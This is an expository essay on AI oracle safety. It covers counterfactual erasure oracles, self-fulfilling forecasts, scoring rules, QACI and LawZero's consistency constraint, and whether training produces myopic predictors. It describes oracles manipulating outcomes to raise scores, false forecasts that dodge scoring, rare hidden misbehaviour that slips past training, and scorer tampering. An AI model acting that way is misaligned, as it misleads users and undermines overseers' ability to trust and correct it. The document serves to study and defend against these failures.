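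max(0, P(yₓ) − P(yₓ′)) ≤ h ≤ min(P(yₓ), 1 − P(yₓ′)).

If 50% of patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups, the share who would recover only with treatment, h, can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If 70% recovered with treatment and 40% without it, the treatment must have helped some people, but h could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Dividing by 0.7 shows that the treatment made the difference for between 43% and 86% of the treated patients who recovered.

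This problem damages the guarantee of accuracy. A Bayesian posterior gives a unique answer here, so a system with a hidden motive has no tie to exploit, but the uniqueness comes from the prior. Both models give the trial results the same probability, so updating on the results leaves the ratio of the models' probabilities unchanged. A system that starts with equal confidence in the two models will say that the recovered patient had a 0.5 chance of recovering untreated, however many patients the trial includes. One that starts with 90% confidence in the harmless model will say 0.9, even though both systems are honest and have updated correctly.

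Bengio and colleagues (2026) require data that eventually reveal as much about the causal model as the observable variables could. Data can fully meet this requirement without separating the two models, because nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared untreated. The researchers accept that people can generally do no more than infer a probability for unobservable matters, such as other people's intentions. They also note that some of their causal models are impossible to tell apart, such as one that derives an object's mass in pounds from its mass in kilograms and one that does the reverse.

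Extra knowledge can solve the problem. If doctors know that the treatment never prevents a recovery, nobody is in the harmed group, and h equals P(yₓ) − P(yₓ′). In the trial with 50% recovery in both groups, the treatment would then have helped nobody. A further measurement may also help. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In one, everybody recovers if treated and nobody recovers otherwise, and in the other the reverse happens. The test would then show that the treatment helps half the patients and harms half. If each group had a 50% recovery rate with and without treatment, the test would not narrow the limits. For a chronic illness, doctors could give and withdraw the treatment in the same patient, although this assumes that the illness returns in the same form.

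Without such knowledge, an oracle should report the whole range. A single number such as 0.5 could mean either that the treatment is known to have made the difference in half of all recoveries or that the trial gives no information about how often it did. The range also matters to a cautious decision-maker, who may want to prepare for the worst case among the theories that fit the data.

Randomised erasure avoids the problem for the one question it is set up to answer, which is how often banks fail when nobody reads the forecast. The scorer observes this directly in the erased episodes. The equivalent question in the trial is how many patients recover untreated, and the answer is 50% under both models. The scorer never has to combine a bank's outcome when the forecast is read with its outcome when the forecast is unread, because it needs only the second in each episode.

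Experiments may not settle whether a forecast changed the outcome in a particular case. Suppose an oracle's operators have run thousands of erasures, in which nobody reads its forecast, and found that 30% of banks fail in these cases and 30% fail when people do read the forecast. A bank fails after its forecast is published, and its owners ask whether it would have survived if nobody had read the forecast. The forecasts may have had no effect on any bank, or they may have ruined 30% of banks and saved another 30%. The share of banks that fail only when people read the forecast could therefore be anything from 0 to 30%, and the probability that publication made the difference to this bank could be anything from 0 to 1. Even an oracle with a perfect record of predicting what happens when nobody reads its forecasts could have no basis for answering the owners.

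The scorer in a twin network needs answers of this kind, but mistakes about individual banks need not distort the oracle's incentive. If the forecasts have no effect, every failed bank would have failed anyway. Under the other theory, every failed bank would have survived if the forecasts had gone unread, and three in seven of the surviving banks would have failed. Both theories give a 30% failure rate when forecasts go unread. The oracle's best answer depends only on that rate, so the scorer can be wrong about each bank as long as it is right about the overall rates with and without readers.

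### Questions that do not identify their subject

A question can also lack a single correct answer because its wording does not specify what it is about. If two banks have similar names, an accurate forecast for the wrong one is no use to the regulators. Some sentences do not state anything definite. Bengio and colleagues do not count "Red is the best color" as a valid statement, but they would accept a sentence that names somebody who prefers red. Adding names, dates and places usually makes an ordinary question specific enough. It is much harder to specify a question's subject within a mathematical description of the entire world.

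Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* describes "question-answer counterfactual interval" (QACI), a plan for an AI that takes actions and whose goal depends on a counterfactual question. A person receives a computer file containing a question and, after an interval, writes a file containing an answer. The AI is supposed to work out what the answer would have been if the first file had contained a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. It then chooses an action that it expects to score well.

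A physical description of the world doesn't label the question file, so the plan must define mathematically how to find it. Leake and Persson consider all worlds that a universal computer could simulate. Within each one, they look for the question with a pair of functions. One function splits the state of the world into the bits of the question and everything else. The other replaces those bits with different ones to produce the counterfactual world. Leake and Persson give more weight to pairs that are simple and quick to compute, and to pairs whose counterfactual worlds share more of their past with the original. Two very large collections of data, which might include the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia, help to pick out the right world. People produce one before the question and the other after it, but before they start the AI.

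Many wrong pairs of functions will also find the question. An earlier version of the plan, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledges that a pair will return "garbage" when applied to most other worlds. The hope is that the correct pairs work often enough to outweigh the noise.

A longer question file prevents accidental matches. On a disk that holds a trillion random bits, a given string of 32 bits is expected to turn up about 230 times by chance, and a given string of 100 bits less than one billion-billionth of a time. The weight on simplicity excludes another kind of false match, in which a function contains the whole question and "finds" it in a stone, because such a function would need a very long description.

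Copies are harder to exclude. The question file may exist in the computer's memory, on its disk and on a backup server, and a simple function may find any of them. If the AI uses the backup, it will model a world in which the backup holds a different question but the person still reads the original one on the screen. Its prediction of the person's answer may then be accurate, but it will be the same whatever question the AI substitutes.

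Weighting by simplicity does not guarantee that the right copy gets nearly all the weight. Suppose each additional bit in a location's description halves its weight, the right location takes 400 bits to describe, and 1,000 wrong locations take 410 bits each. Each wrong location has 1/1,024 of the right one's weight, but together they have almost as much, so the right location has about half the total. Leake and Persson combine the results from all the locations, perhaps by averaging, so nearly half of the AI's goal would come from wrong locations.

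An attacker who wanted to control the AI could also deliberately create the same question file elsewhere and arrange for a different answer to follow it. Leake and Persson therefore prefer the matching world-states that are closest in time, which should favour the original over a later forgery. This does not distinguish the original from a copy that the computer made while saving the file. They also give the answers a signature that people can compute but the AI cannot. One idea is to make the signature require a quantum computer and run the AI only on ordinary ones. They considered tying the locations more closely to the AI's code or actions, but were not sure this would help with the failures that concerned them.

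Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the operators of their low-bandwidth oracle could reward it for meeting an aim they never state, because the operators will recognise a good answer when they see one. A sufficiently intelligent oracle would work out what they wanted. The operators' later judgement then determines what the question means, but this also gives the oracle an incentive to influence that judgement.

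The phrase "nobody reads this answer" can be unclear. It might or might not cover cases where a trading program processes the forecast without any person seeing it, or where somebody reads a summary instead of the full text. When the operators stage an erasure, the device that hides the output settles the matter in practice, because the oracle's reward depends on what happens when the output is hidden. In a computed erasure, the designers have to decide such cases in advance, because overlooking any route by which the answer could affect the outcome would restore the oracle's incentive to manipulate.

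In QACI, no physical event determines what the question refers to. An AI that picks the backup file does so because that file was slightly easier to describe, not to deceive anybody. A proof that the AI has no incentive to mislead would therefore not reveal the mistake.

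## Predictions that change what they predict

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Many users would prefer a forecast that stays correct after they read it and react. A question may have several such forecasts or none, and an oracle rewarded for accuracy can increase its reward by causing one outcome instead of another.

Let f(q) be the probability of an event once somebody announces that its probability is q. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats putting a prediction into use as an intervention, so f(q) is the probability of the event given do(announcement = q). A forecast is self-consistent if

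q = f(q).

Mathematicians call such a q a fixed point of f.

Suppose the depositors of a run-prone bank stay calm if the forecast probability of failure is below 0.5 and rush to withdraw otherwise. The bank fails with probability 0.2 after any announcement below 0.5, and with probability 0.95 after any announcement of 0.5 or more. Both 0.2 and 0.95 are therefore self-consistent, meaning that each is the true probability of failure once announced. Under the score −(F − o)², where F is the forecast and o is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it doesn't, a self-consistent forecast q earns −q(1 − q) on average. This is −0.16 for 0.2 and −0.0475 for 0.95. Every other announcement is inaccurate and earns less than the self-consistent one on its side of 0.5. If people read its answers, a score-maximising oracle therefore announces 0.95 and causes the run. This forecast is honest, and it scores higher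 than 0.2 because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than a doubtful one.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) gives a similar example from financial markets, citing work by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo on the Black-Scholes-Merton model of option prices, which "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved.

Forecasts can also make themselves wrong. Suppose regulators supervise a second bank and rescue it if the forecast probability of failure is 0.5 or more. The bank fails with probability 0.3 if rescued and 0.8 if not. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any other is too high, so no forecast is self-consistent. A forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing exactly 0.5, although the bank's chance of failure is then 0.3.

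*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a grimmer example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, just too low to trigger the care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while any forecast that triggers the care has an error above 0.41.

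These cases have no solution because f jumps. If f is continuous, then f(q) − q is at least 0 when q = 0 and at most 0 when q = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere. For example, if some regulators act sooner than others, f might fall in a straight line from 0.8 at q = 0.45 to 0.3 at q = 0.55. A forecast of about 0.508 would then be self-consistent.

### What proper scoring rules reward

The usual argument for proper scoring rules assumes that the forecast cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption explicitly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined what these rules reward when the forecast can influence the event.

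One of their examples is a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 each score −0.09. Forecasting a run with certainty raises its probability to 0.946, so that forecast scores −0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore harmful, and it also slightly overstates the probability of a run.

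The general recipe for scoring rules, with its convex function g, explains why. Once people read o, the expected value of F is f(o), so the oracle's expected score is g(o) + (f(o) − o)g′(o). Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, the slope of this expression is zero there, which gives

o − f(o) = f′(o) · g′(o) / g″(o).

The left side is the forecast's error, which is zero only if a small change in the forecast would not affect the event, or if g is flat at that point. For squared error, g(o) = o² − o, and the right side is f′(o)(o − ½). So if higher forecasts make the event more likely, the oracle's forecasts are too high when they are above one half and too low when they are below it.

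Suppose a bank's chance of failure is f(o) = 0.3 + α(o − 0.3) when the forecast is o, where α measures how strongly the forecast affects that chance. If α is below 1, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.3.

| Influence α | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of failure after it | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.2975 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
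| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With an influence of 0.5, the oracle announces no risk of failure, but the bank fails 15% of the time. With an influence of 0.8, the error is smaller only because the announcement moves the bank's failure rate closer to the forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an f for which that probability is the only self-consistent forecast and yet some other forecast scores higher. They also show that this is the normal case. If f is a random smooth function that meets some mild conditions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring. (The run-prone bank is an exception because its f is flat on both sides of the jump.)

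To measure the typical error, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear functions for questions with five possible outcomes and dropped 52 that took too long to solve. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. The error correlated more strongly with the location of the self-consistent forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31). The researchers calculated the best forecasts directly rather than training a system, so these figures describe the incentive, not what an AI would learn.

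With only two outcomes, designers can make the error as small as they like. If g(o) = e^(Ko), then g′/g″ is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. But the penalty for a small mistake is proportional to g″, so it varies greatly between forecasts. If the steepest slope is 0.5 and the designers tolerate an error of 0.01, they need K = 50, and the penalty for a small mistake is then about 4,000 times as large at a forecast of 2/3 as at 1/2. A system trained this way might forecast badly where the penalty is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

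With three or more outcomes, no rule works. When the influence is small, designers must accept an error at least proportional to it. This is because a forecast with three probabilities can move in more than one direction. Under any rule, the oracle can shift its forecast between points where an honest report would earn the same, and for some f this shift moves the real probabilities to values that earn it more.

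Even the exponential rule favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. An honest forecast earns g(q), and g(o) = e^(Ko) rises with o, so the oracle still announces 0.95 for the run-prone bank. Designers could reverse this preference with g(o) = e^(−Ko), which favours 0.2. But if somebody asked for the probability that the bank survives, the self-consistent answers would be 0.8 and 0.05. The same rule would favour 0.05, and announcing that forecast would cause the run.

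*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reports a more hopeful result for questions with two outcomes. In a model that includes audits, strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation, but a simple class of other scoring rules does deter it.

### Stability instead of the best score

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. As Oesterheld and colleagues restate their definitions, using a model with parameters θ produces data Z with distribution D(θ), and the model's loss is ℓ(Z; θ). A model is performatively optimal if θ minimises the expected loss when Z comes from D(θ), so it can do well by changing the data. A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if no other θ has a lower expected loss with the data distribution fixed at D(θ*). A single forecast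 scored by a strictly proper rule is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

One way to look for a stable forecast is to publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, publish that frequency as the next forecast, and repeat. Each round replaces q with f(q). In the linear example with an influence of 0.5, a forecast that starts at 0 becomes 0.15, then 0.225, then 0.2625, halving its distance from 0.3 each round. At the run-prone bank, the forecast settles at 0.2 if it starts below 0.5 and at 0.95 otherwise. At the supervised bank, it alternates between 0.8 and 0.3 forever.

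This procedure never rewards a forecast for influencing events, because each round treats the latest results as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system built this way would probably be safer than one that maximises its score. Its forecasts would be honest, and the starting point, rather than a goal such as making the world more predictable, would determine which self-consistent forecast it reached. But a bad starting point could still lead to a forecast that causes a bank run, as a bad incentive could.

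Stability does not guarantee a good score either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated in a very demanding sense, taking people's reactions into account, and still have the highest possible loss. In the simplest case, f(q) = q for every q, so every forecast is self-consistent, including 0.5, which has the worst expected score.

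### How bad a self-consistent forecast can be

In *Predicting perverse donors*, Armstrong argues that a self-consistent prediction can be arbitrarily far from what would have happened without it. A donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and can give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, he asks the charity to predict how much he will give. If it predicts £P, he tears up the cheque and writes one for £(P − 1), so the only accurate prediction is £0. If he adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case, and subtracting a penny would have the same result as subtracting £100.

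A less odd donor can produce the same effect. Suppose a donor gives a fixed sum of £10,000 plus 99% of the prediction. The self-consistent prediction is £10,000 / (1 − 0.99), or £1,000,000. If the fixed sum falls by £1,000, the self-consistent prediction falls by £100,000. The closer the influence (here 0.99) is to 1, the more a small change in the fixed sum changes the prediction.

Armstrong concedes that most donors and institutions are less sensitive than this, and that self-fulfilling predictions mostly occur where events could easily have gone either way. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI tells the owner of a profitable company that next year's profit will be zero, the owner may give up and close it. If the AI predicts ten million dollars, he may cancel everything except the one gamble that could earn that much. Armstrong's most exotic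 example is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20, whose digits spell "SUPERINT" when read as positions in the alphabet. The owner might take this as advice to build a superintelligence, which could then make the prediction come true.

A commenter objected that a simple predictor trained on past data would never find such answers, because the data contain nothing like them. Armstrong replied that it might learn gradually. People adjust their behaviour a little even to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor that learns which forecasts come true also learns how people respond. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* suggests that the predictor might not need a detailed model of itself, only a rough belief that its predictions always seem to come true. Nobody has shown that this learning would produce an answer like "SUPERINT", but the zero-profit forecast requires neither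 a hidden message nor unusual intelligence.

### Predictors that compete

If a forecast affects events only through what one decision-maker does next, the decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. Each forecast takes its action as given, but the oracle can still influence which action the decision-maker takes.

In Hudson's hospital example, the honest forecasts are a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the oracle reports them, the doctors give the care, and the oracle's expected score is −0.16. If it instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the doctors withhold the care, so the false claim is never tested. Only the accurate 90% forecast is scored, and the oracle's expected score rises to −0.09. Othman and Sandholm had earlier proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor avoids this problem if the rule treats all outcomes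 alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose two predictors both forecast a 95% risk with care. The doctors withhold care, and each predictor scores 0. If one of them switches to the honest forecast of 20%, the doctors give care and its rival's false forecast is scored. The honest predictor then scores 0.75², or about 0.56, so the joint lie is unstable. Neither predictor gains from making the patient's fate more predictable, because that helps both equally.

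Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, and that the decision-maker takes the truly preferred action in every equilibrium. A predictor loses by misreporting the risk of the action taken, but may still slightly misreport the risks of the other actions. Hudson also proves that only this kind of zero-sum scoring can create the incentive for honesty. In a toy environment, zero-sum training improved both the forecasts and the decisions. It also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned, faster and more fully than taking away the incentive for that behaviour did.

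The proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. The method also needs a decision-maker who can list the possible actions and commit to a rule for choosing among them, which a hospital may be able to do but a crowd of depositors cannot. The method could also fail if two copies of one system expect to give the same answer, as in the argument about oracles that reason alike. Each copy would expect a score of 0 whatever it said, so the reward would give it no reason to be honest.

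### What the unread answer gains and loses

A counterfactual answer avoids the choice between self-consistent forecasts, because the probability of failure when nobody reads the forecast has one value, however people would react to an announcement. Armstrong (2019) says in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the definition contains no loops. However, the answer may be wrong once people read it.

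| Bank | Self-consistent forecasts | Chance of failure if unread, and so the counterfactual answer | Chance once people read that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-prone | 0.2 and 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Run-prone, amid rumours | 0.2 and 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Supervised | None | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For the supervised bank, the inaccurate answer is useful because it prompts the rescue. When rumours are circulating, the counterfactual oracle's answer causes a run, even though the oracle had no incentive to cause one. A prediction may also have to change the outcome a lot to be accurate. In the experiment with 26 fictional companies, a published forecast would have been accurate only if it predicted 1.75 times the profit that a company would have made had nobody read the forecast.

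Armstrong suggests comparing an oracle's ordinary prediction with its counterfactual one to see how manipulative the ordinary one might be. For the run-prone bank, the ordinary prediction is 0.95 and the counterfactual one is 0.3, and a gap that large would be a clear warning. But the gap reflects any influence the prediction has, good or bad, so a forecast that prompted a welcome rescue would look just as suspicious.

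A unique answer also requires a single oracle, or one erasure draw shared by all the oracles. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. If two such oracles make forecasts for the run-prone bank, each is accurate by its own standard when both answer 0.2 and also when both answer 0.95, so the ambiguity returns. Stable answers don't have to be fixed points, contrary to what Rubi and Johannes conclude. For the supervised bank, one oracle could answer 0.8 and the other 0.3, and each would be right about what happens if people read only the other's answer.

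### The Scientist AI's consistency constraint

LawZero's design aims for forecasts that remain accurate after release, without giving the Predictor a reason to prefer one over another. For every number q that the system might release, the Predictor estimates the probability of the event given that release. Each of these estimates has a definite target, so the Predictor never has to solve q = f(q). The problem arises only when the surrounding program, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, decides which number to release. They ask that the number satisfy

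q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, y is the statement in question and x is the context. This is the equation q = f(q) again, with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true f.

If several numbers satisfy the constraint, the Scaffold must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. These may include the training objective, calibration on the fixed data, how closely a candidate satisfies the constraint, fixed test suites, and the Predictor's own estimate of harm. At the run-prone bank, 0.2 and 0.95 both satisfy the constraint exactly, and because both forecasts come from the same Predictor, its performance on fixed data does not distinguish them. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the Scaffold releases 0.2 because its estimated harm is lower.

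If no number satisfies the constraint, the Scaffold can release one that comes as close as possible. For the supervised bank this is 0.5, which differs from the resulting probability by 0.2. A score-maximising oracle would give the same answer.

These rules move the choice from the Predictor to the people who write the criteria. This is an improvement because people can read, debate and test a criterion before anyone uses the system, whereas a score-maximiser would have chosen the bank run to maximise its score. But somebody still has to decide which outcome is better. Rubi and Johannes point out that asking an oracle to choose the forecast that is best for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, which oracles were supposed to avoid. The decision is easy when one outcome is a solvent bank and the other is a bank run, but if an election forecast helps whichever candidate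 it favours, whoever writes the criterion may be choosing the winner.

The criteria also apply only to candidates the Scaffold finds. If the Scaffold searches by repeatedly replacing q with the Predictor's estimate and starts at 0.6, it finds 0.95 and never reaches 0.2. An audit therefore has to cover the search as well as the final choice.

The Predictor could still determine the result through its estimates. Suppose it wrongly estimates that the run-prone bank would fail with probability 0.6 after any forecast below 0.5. Then 0.95 is the only number that satisfies the constraint, and the Scaffold releases it. The run follows, as predicted, and produces no evidence about what a lower forecast would have done. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small opportunities for forecasts to influence events and adding the results to the training data, which would test some such estimates. Where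 estimates remain untested, the audited choice depends on the Predictor's honesty about the effects of forecasts that are never announced.

Repeated choices among self-consistent forecasts can also move an outcome a long way. Bengio and colleagues describe a value that moves up or down by one at each step, where any forecast between ¼ and ¾ for the probability of an upward move is self-consistent. A program that released ¾ whenever the value was below 10 and ¼ whenever it was above 10 would move the value from 0 to 10 in about 20 steps on average and then keep it nearby. Every forecast would be accurate, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The criteria therefore have to govern the whole sequence.

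Audited selection cannot help when the only self-consistent forecast is a bad one. For the donor who subtracts a pound, £0 is the only self-consistent forecast, so there is nothing to select from. The counterfactual answer is £1,000,000, the amount on the original cheque. It would be wrong by one pound, because the charity would receive £999,999.

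## Whether training produces the system the proof describes

The erasure proof concerns a system that maximises its score on answers nobody reads. Engineers cannot write that aim directly into a neural network. They adjust the network's parameters after each scored answer so that similar questions will get better-scoring answers, and they use the resulting network. Training therefore selects only for good answers on scored episodes. If two networks give the same answers on those episodes, they get the same scores, even if one is the maximiser in the proof and the other would behave differently when people read its answers.

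The random draw limits how far the trained network can diverge from the system the proof describes. The network has to answer before the draw, so if it often manipulates its readers, it also scores worse in erased episodes and training corrects it. Training can miss rare misbehaviour, however. Suppose a network answers honestly except on the one question in 10,000 where a false answer would do the most damage. At a 1% erasure rate, training scores about 100 of the 10,000 answers and has a 99% chance of missing the false one. The gap widens if the operators stop the erasures after a trial period, or if they train the network only on records from before it had readers.

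### Supervised learning on random questions

In supervised learning, a network learns to reproduce the correct labels for its inputs. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the erasure design is a version of this. The labels come from a process that the network's answers cannot influence, learning continues for as long as the system is in use, and a random draw picks the questions to learn from. When an erasure occurs, the current question becomes a training example.

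Dai at first thought this made the design safer than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and may find ways to tamper with them. Alex Turner, another writer on AI safety, objected that a physical machine computes the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and that this machine is in the same world as the oracle. The discussion that followed distinguished three aims that a trained network might have:

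- to make the scorer's output as low as possible, by tampering if necessary
- to bring its answer and the recorded outcome close together, by changing the outcome if necessary
- to bring them close together while treating the outcome as something it cannot affect

All three networks answer 0.3 for the bank as long as training gives them no chance to tamper with the scorer or influence the bank. The designers want the third, which one participant called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system's own aim to match the one it was trained on. Dai listed it among several problems that erasure doesn't solve, and he thought it was wrong, or at least misleading, for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe.

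The third aim seems unnatural for a system that makes plans, but less so for a simple predictor, which may never represent its own influence. Rubi and Johannes add an argument from simplicity. A network that reports its estimates and a network that maximises its score both have to estimate probabilities, but the second must also calculate which report would score best. In training, that extra calculation always returns the estimate itself, so it achieves nothing, and training may well produce a network without it. This is a reasonable guess about which network is easier to find, but it gives no assurance about a very capable network.

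Armstrong showed that the design works without a reward, after Christiano asked whether it needed one. The system receives a history h of observations and its own past predictions, with a marker e just before each prediction that was erased. To make a new prediction, it computes the best forecast of the next observation given h followed by e, whether or not that prediction will be erased. As in the version with a reward, an erased prediction must make no difference to what comes next. In the bank example, the system finds that 30% of banks failed in months marked e, so it predicts 0.3 for the coming month. It has no reward that a panic or a release could increase. But "the best forecast given h and e" is a specification, and engineers still have to train a system to meet it. They can check the result only in months when an erasure really happened.

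One critic also objected to the general approach, complaining in an online discussion that the design depends on out-engineering a superintelligence, and that the designers would probably overlook some corner case. Another participant replied that this is true of AI safety as a whole. The critic answered that a good proposal should identify why manipulation happens and remove the cause, so that the system is less inclined to work against its designers. The erasure design removes one cause from the reward formula, because readers' reactions can no longer raise the reward. The objection still applies to whatever else the network may have learned to pursue.

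### Concern for one question at a time

The proof also assumes a system that cares about nothing after the current episode. A participant in the same discussion couldn't see how shutting the machine down would produce such a system, since everything resets between episodes and the system never receives information about the shutdown rule. Designers could instead limit the reward to one episode, but training on that reward might not produce a system that cares only about that episode.

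Whether training produces the system the proof describes depends partly on the learning algorithm. A commenter on Dai's post imagined one that keeps a network unchanged after each success and randomises all its parameters after each failure. Suppose this algorithm is equally likely to produce either of two networks. The first succeeds on 80% of questions. The second succeeds on only 70% of first questions, because it gives up some accuracy to steer people towards easier ones, but it then succeeds on 95% of those that follow. The first lasts 5 questions on average and the second lasts 15, so the steering network is in place three quarters of the time. The algorithm doesn't reward networks for looking ahead, but those that make their later questions easier survive longer.

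Gradient descent, the standard method, changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current question, so it pushes a network away from giving up accuracy on that question for the sake of later ones. Another participant said that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on good performance within each episode.

Evan Hubinger still worried about systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to value later rewards within an episode. The designers choose where an episode ends, and he thought a system that acts in the real world might naturally value rewards after that point too, because systems that do so may be simpler or easier for training to find. Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning may have no steps within an episode, so it would not learn to value later rewards in this way. Dai also argued that if the oracle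 sacrificed accuracy on the current question for the sake of later ones, gradient descent would gradually eliminate that sacrifice.

Dai's argument works for sacrifices that show up during training. A network's objective might include later questions, but if the network finds no opportunity to influence them during training, its answers would match those of a network whose objective doesn't include them. Rubi and Johannes make this point about training on historical data. They think myopia, their term for an objective that covers only the current prediction, could plausibly arise by default. But they see nothing in training that pushes towards it and no current method that could verify it.

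Rubi and Johannes nevertheless consider myopia "quite likely necessary" for a safe oracle. Without it, even a counterfactual oracle can gain by distorting today's answer, as in the earlier example of the safer bank. If its objective is the highest total accuracy over its lifetime, it will steer people towards asking many easy questions quickly, and if its objective is the lowest total error, it will try to make them stop asking. They think myopia may also be close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous it is for an oracle to choose among self-consistent forecasts.

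An oracle might try to give the forecast that looks most accurate now, or it might try to have been accurate once the result is in. Oracles with these two aims behave identically unless the second kind can affect the result after answering. If it forecasts a bank failure on Monday and regulators ask it on Tuesday how to calm depositors, it has a reason to give them bad advice so that the bank fails. Historical training data contain no such opportunities, so the two kinds would behave identically on them.

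### Ignoring every effect of the answer

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores any connection between its answer and the world it predicts. Other oracles account for the effects of their answers, and some also treat their own answer as evidence, for instance about what a similar system will say. The difference shows in the example of the run-prone bank, which fails with probability 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast, 0.2 if people read a forecast below 0.5, and 0.95 if they read a higher one. Each oracle in the table tries to give the forecast that will score best by its own reasoning.

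| Situation | Ignores all effects | Considers what its answer causes | Also treats its answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old records with no published forecasts | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People read its answer | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nobody reads its answer, but people read a copy's | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 |

In the bottom row, the first two oracles treat the copy's answer as fixed, and I assume they expect it to be below 0.5. The third oracle reasons that the copy will give the same answer it does, so it announces 0.95 to get the more predictable outcome. Training on old records corresponds to the top row and doesn't show which kind of oracle it has produced.

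 Hiding the answer makes the second oracle behave like the first, but the third needs a counterfactual with no copies in it.

Rubi and Johannes consider three options. The first is to hide one answer. Operators know how to train for this, but people tend to ask important questions again in other words, which accidentally puts the oracle in the bottom row. The second is to imagine a world where oracles are impossible, which would remove the copies. That world would be very unlike ours, so predictions about it might help with safety research but not with decisions about when to release an AI. Operators also cannot create such a world at random to score the predictions. The third is to imagine that a simple system giving fixed probabilities replaces the oracle. This keeps the imagined world close to the real one and gives a unique answer, but somebody has to choose the replacement. They conclude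 that some counterfactuals nobody knows how to implement are safer than the ones people can implement.

An oracle that predicts a counterfactual world may also still take the real one into account. A person who says who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman is describing a fictional world, but may choose the answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could know that its forecast is about a world where nobody reads it and still shape it to influence its actual readers. Rubi and Johannes would therefore prefer an oracle that does not know its predictions can affect anything. They admit that this is hard to build, since a capable system might work out its own situation from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". One commenter preferred to give a system an unusual goal rather than impair its understanding, arguing that an unnatural gap in its knowledge is unlikely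 to last.

LawZero describes its own requirement, consequence invariance, as a property of training that prevents feedback about downstream outcomes. Engineers can inspect what goes into a training signal much more easily than they can establish what a network ignores. But the test in the top row of the table also involves no such feedback, and all three oracles pass it, so the safety case still needs an argument that training is unlikely to produce the dangerous oracles.

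### Experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether changing the learning algorithm could make a short-sighted learner act as if it cared about the future. In the paper, an incentive is "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it did not. The experiments use very small systems, so the causes of the behaviour are easy to trace.

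In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will not vary in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's loss. The learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

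The second test is a Prisoner's Dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperation is a failure here because it means the learner is giving up reward now to get more later.

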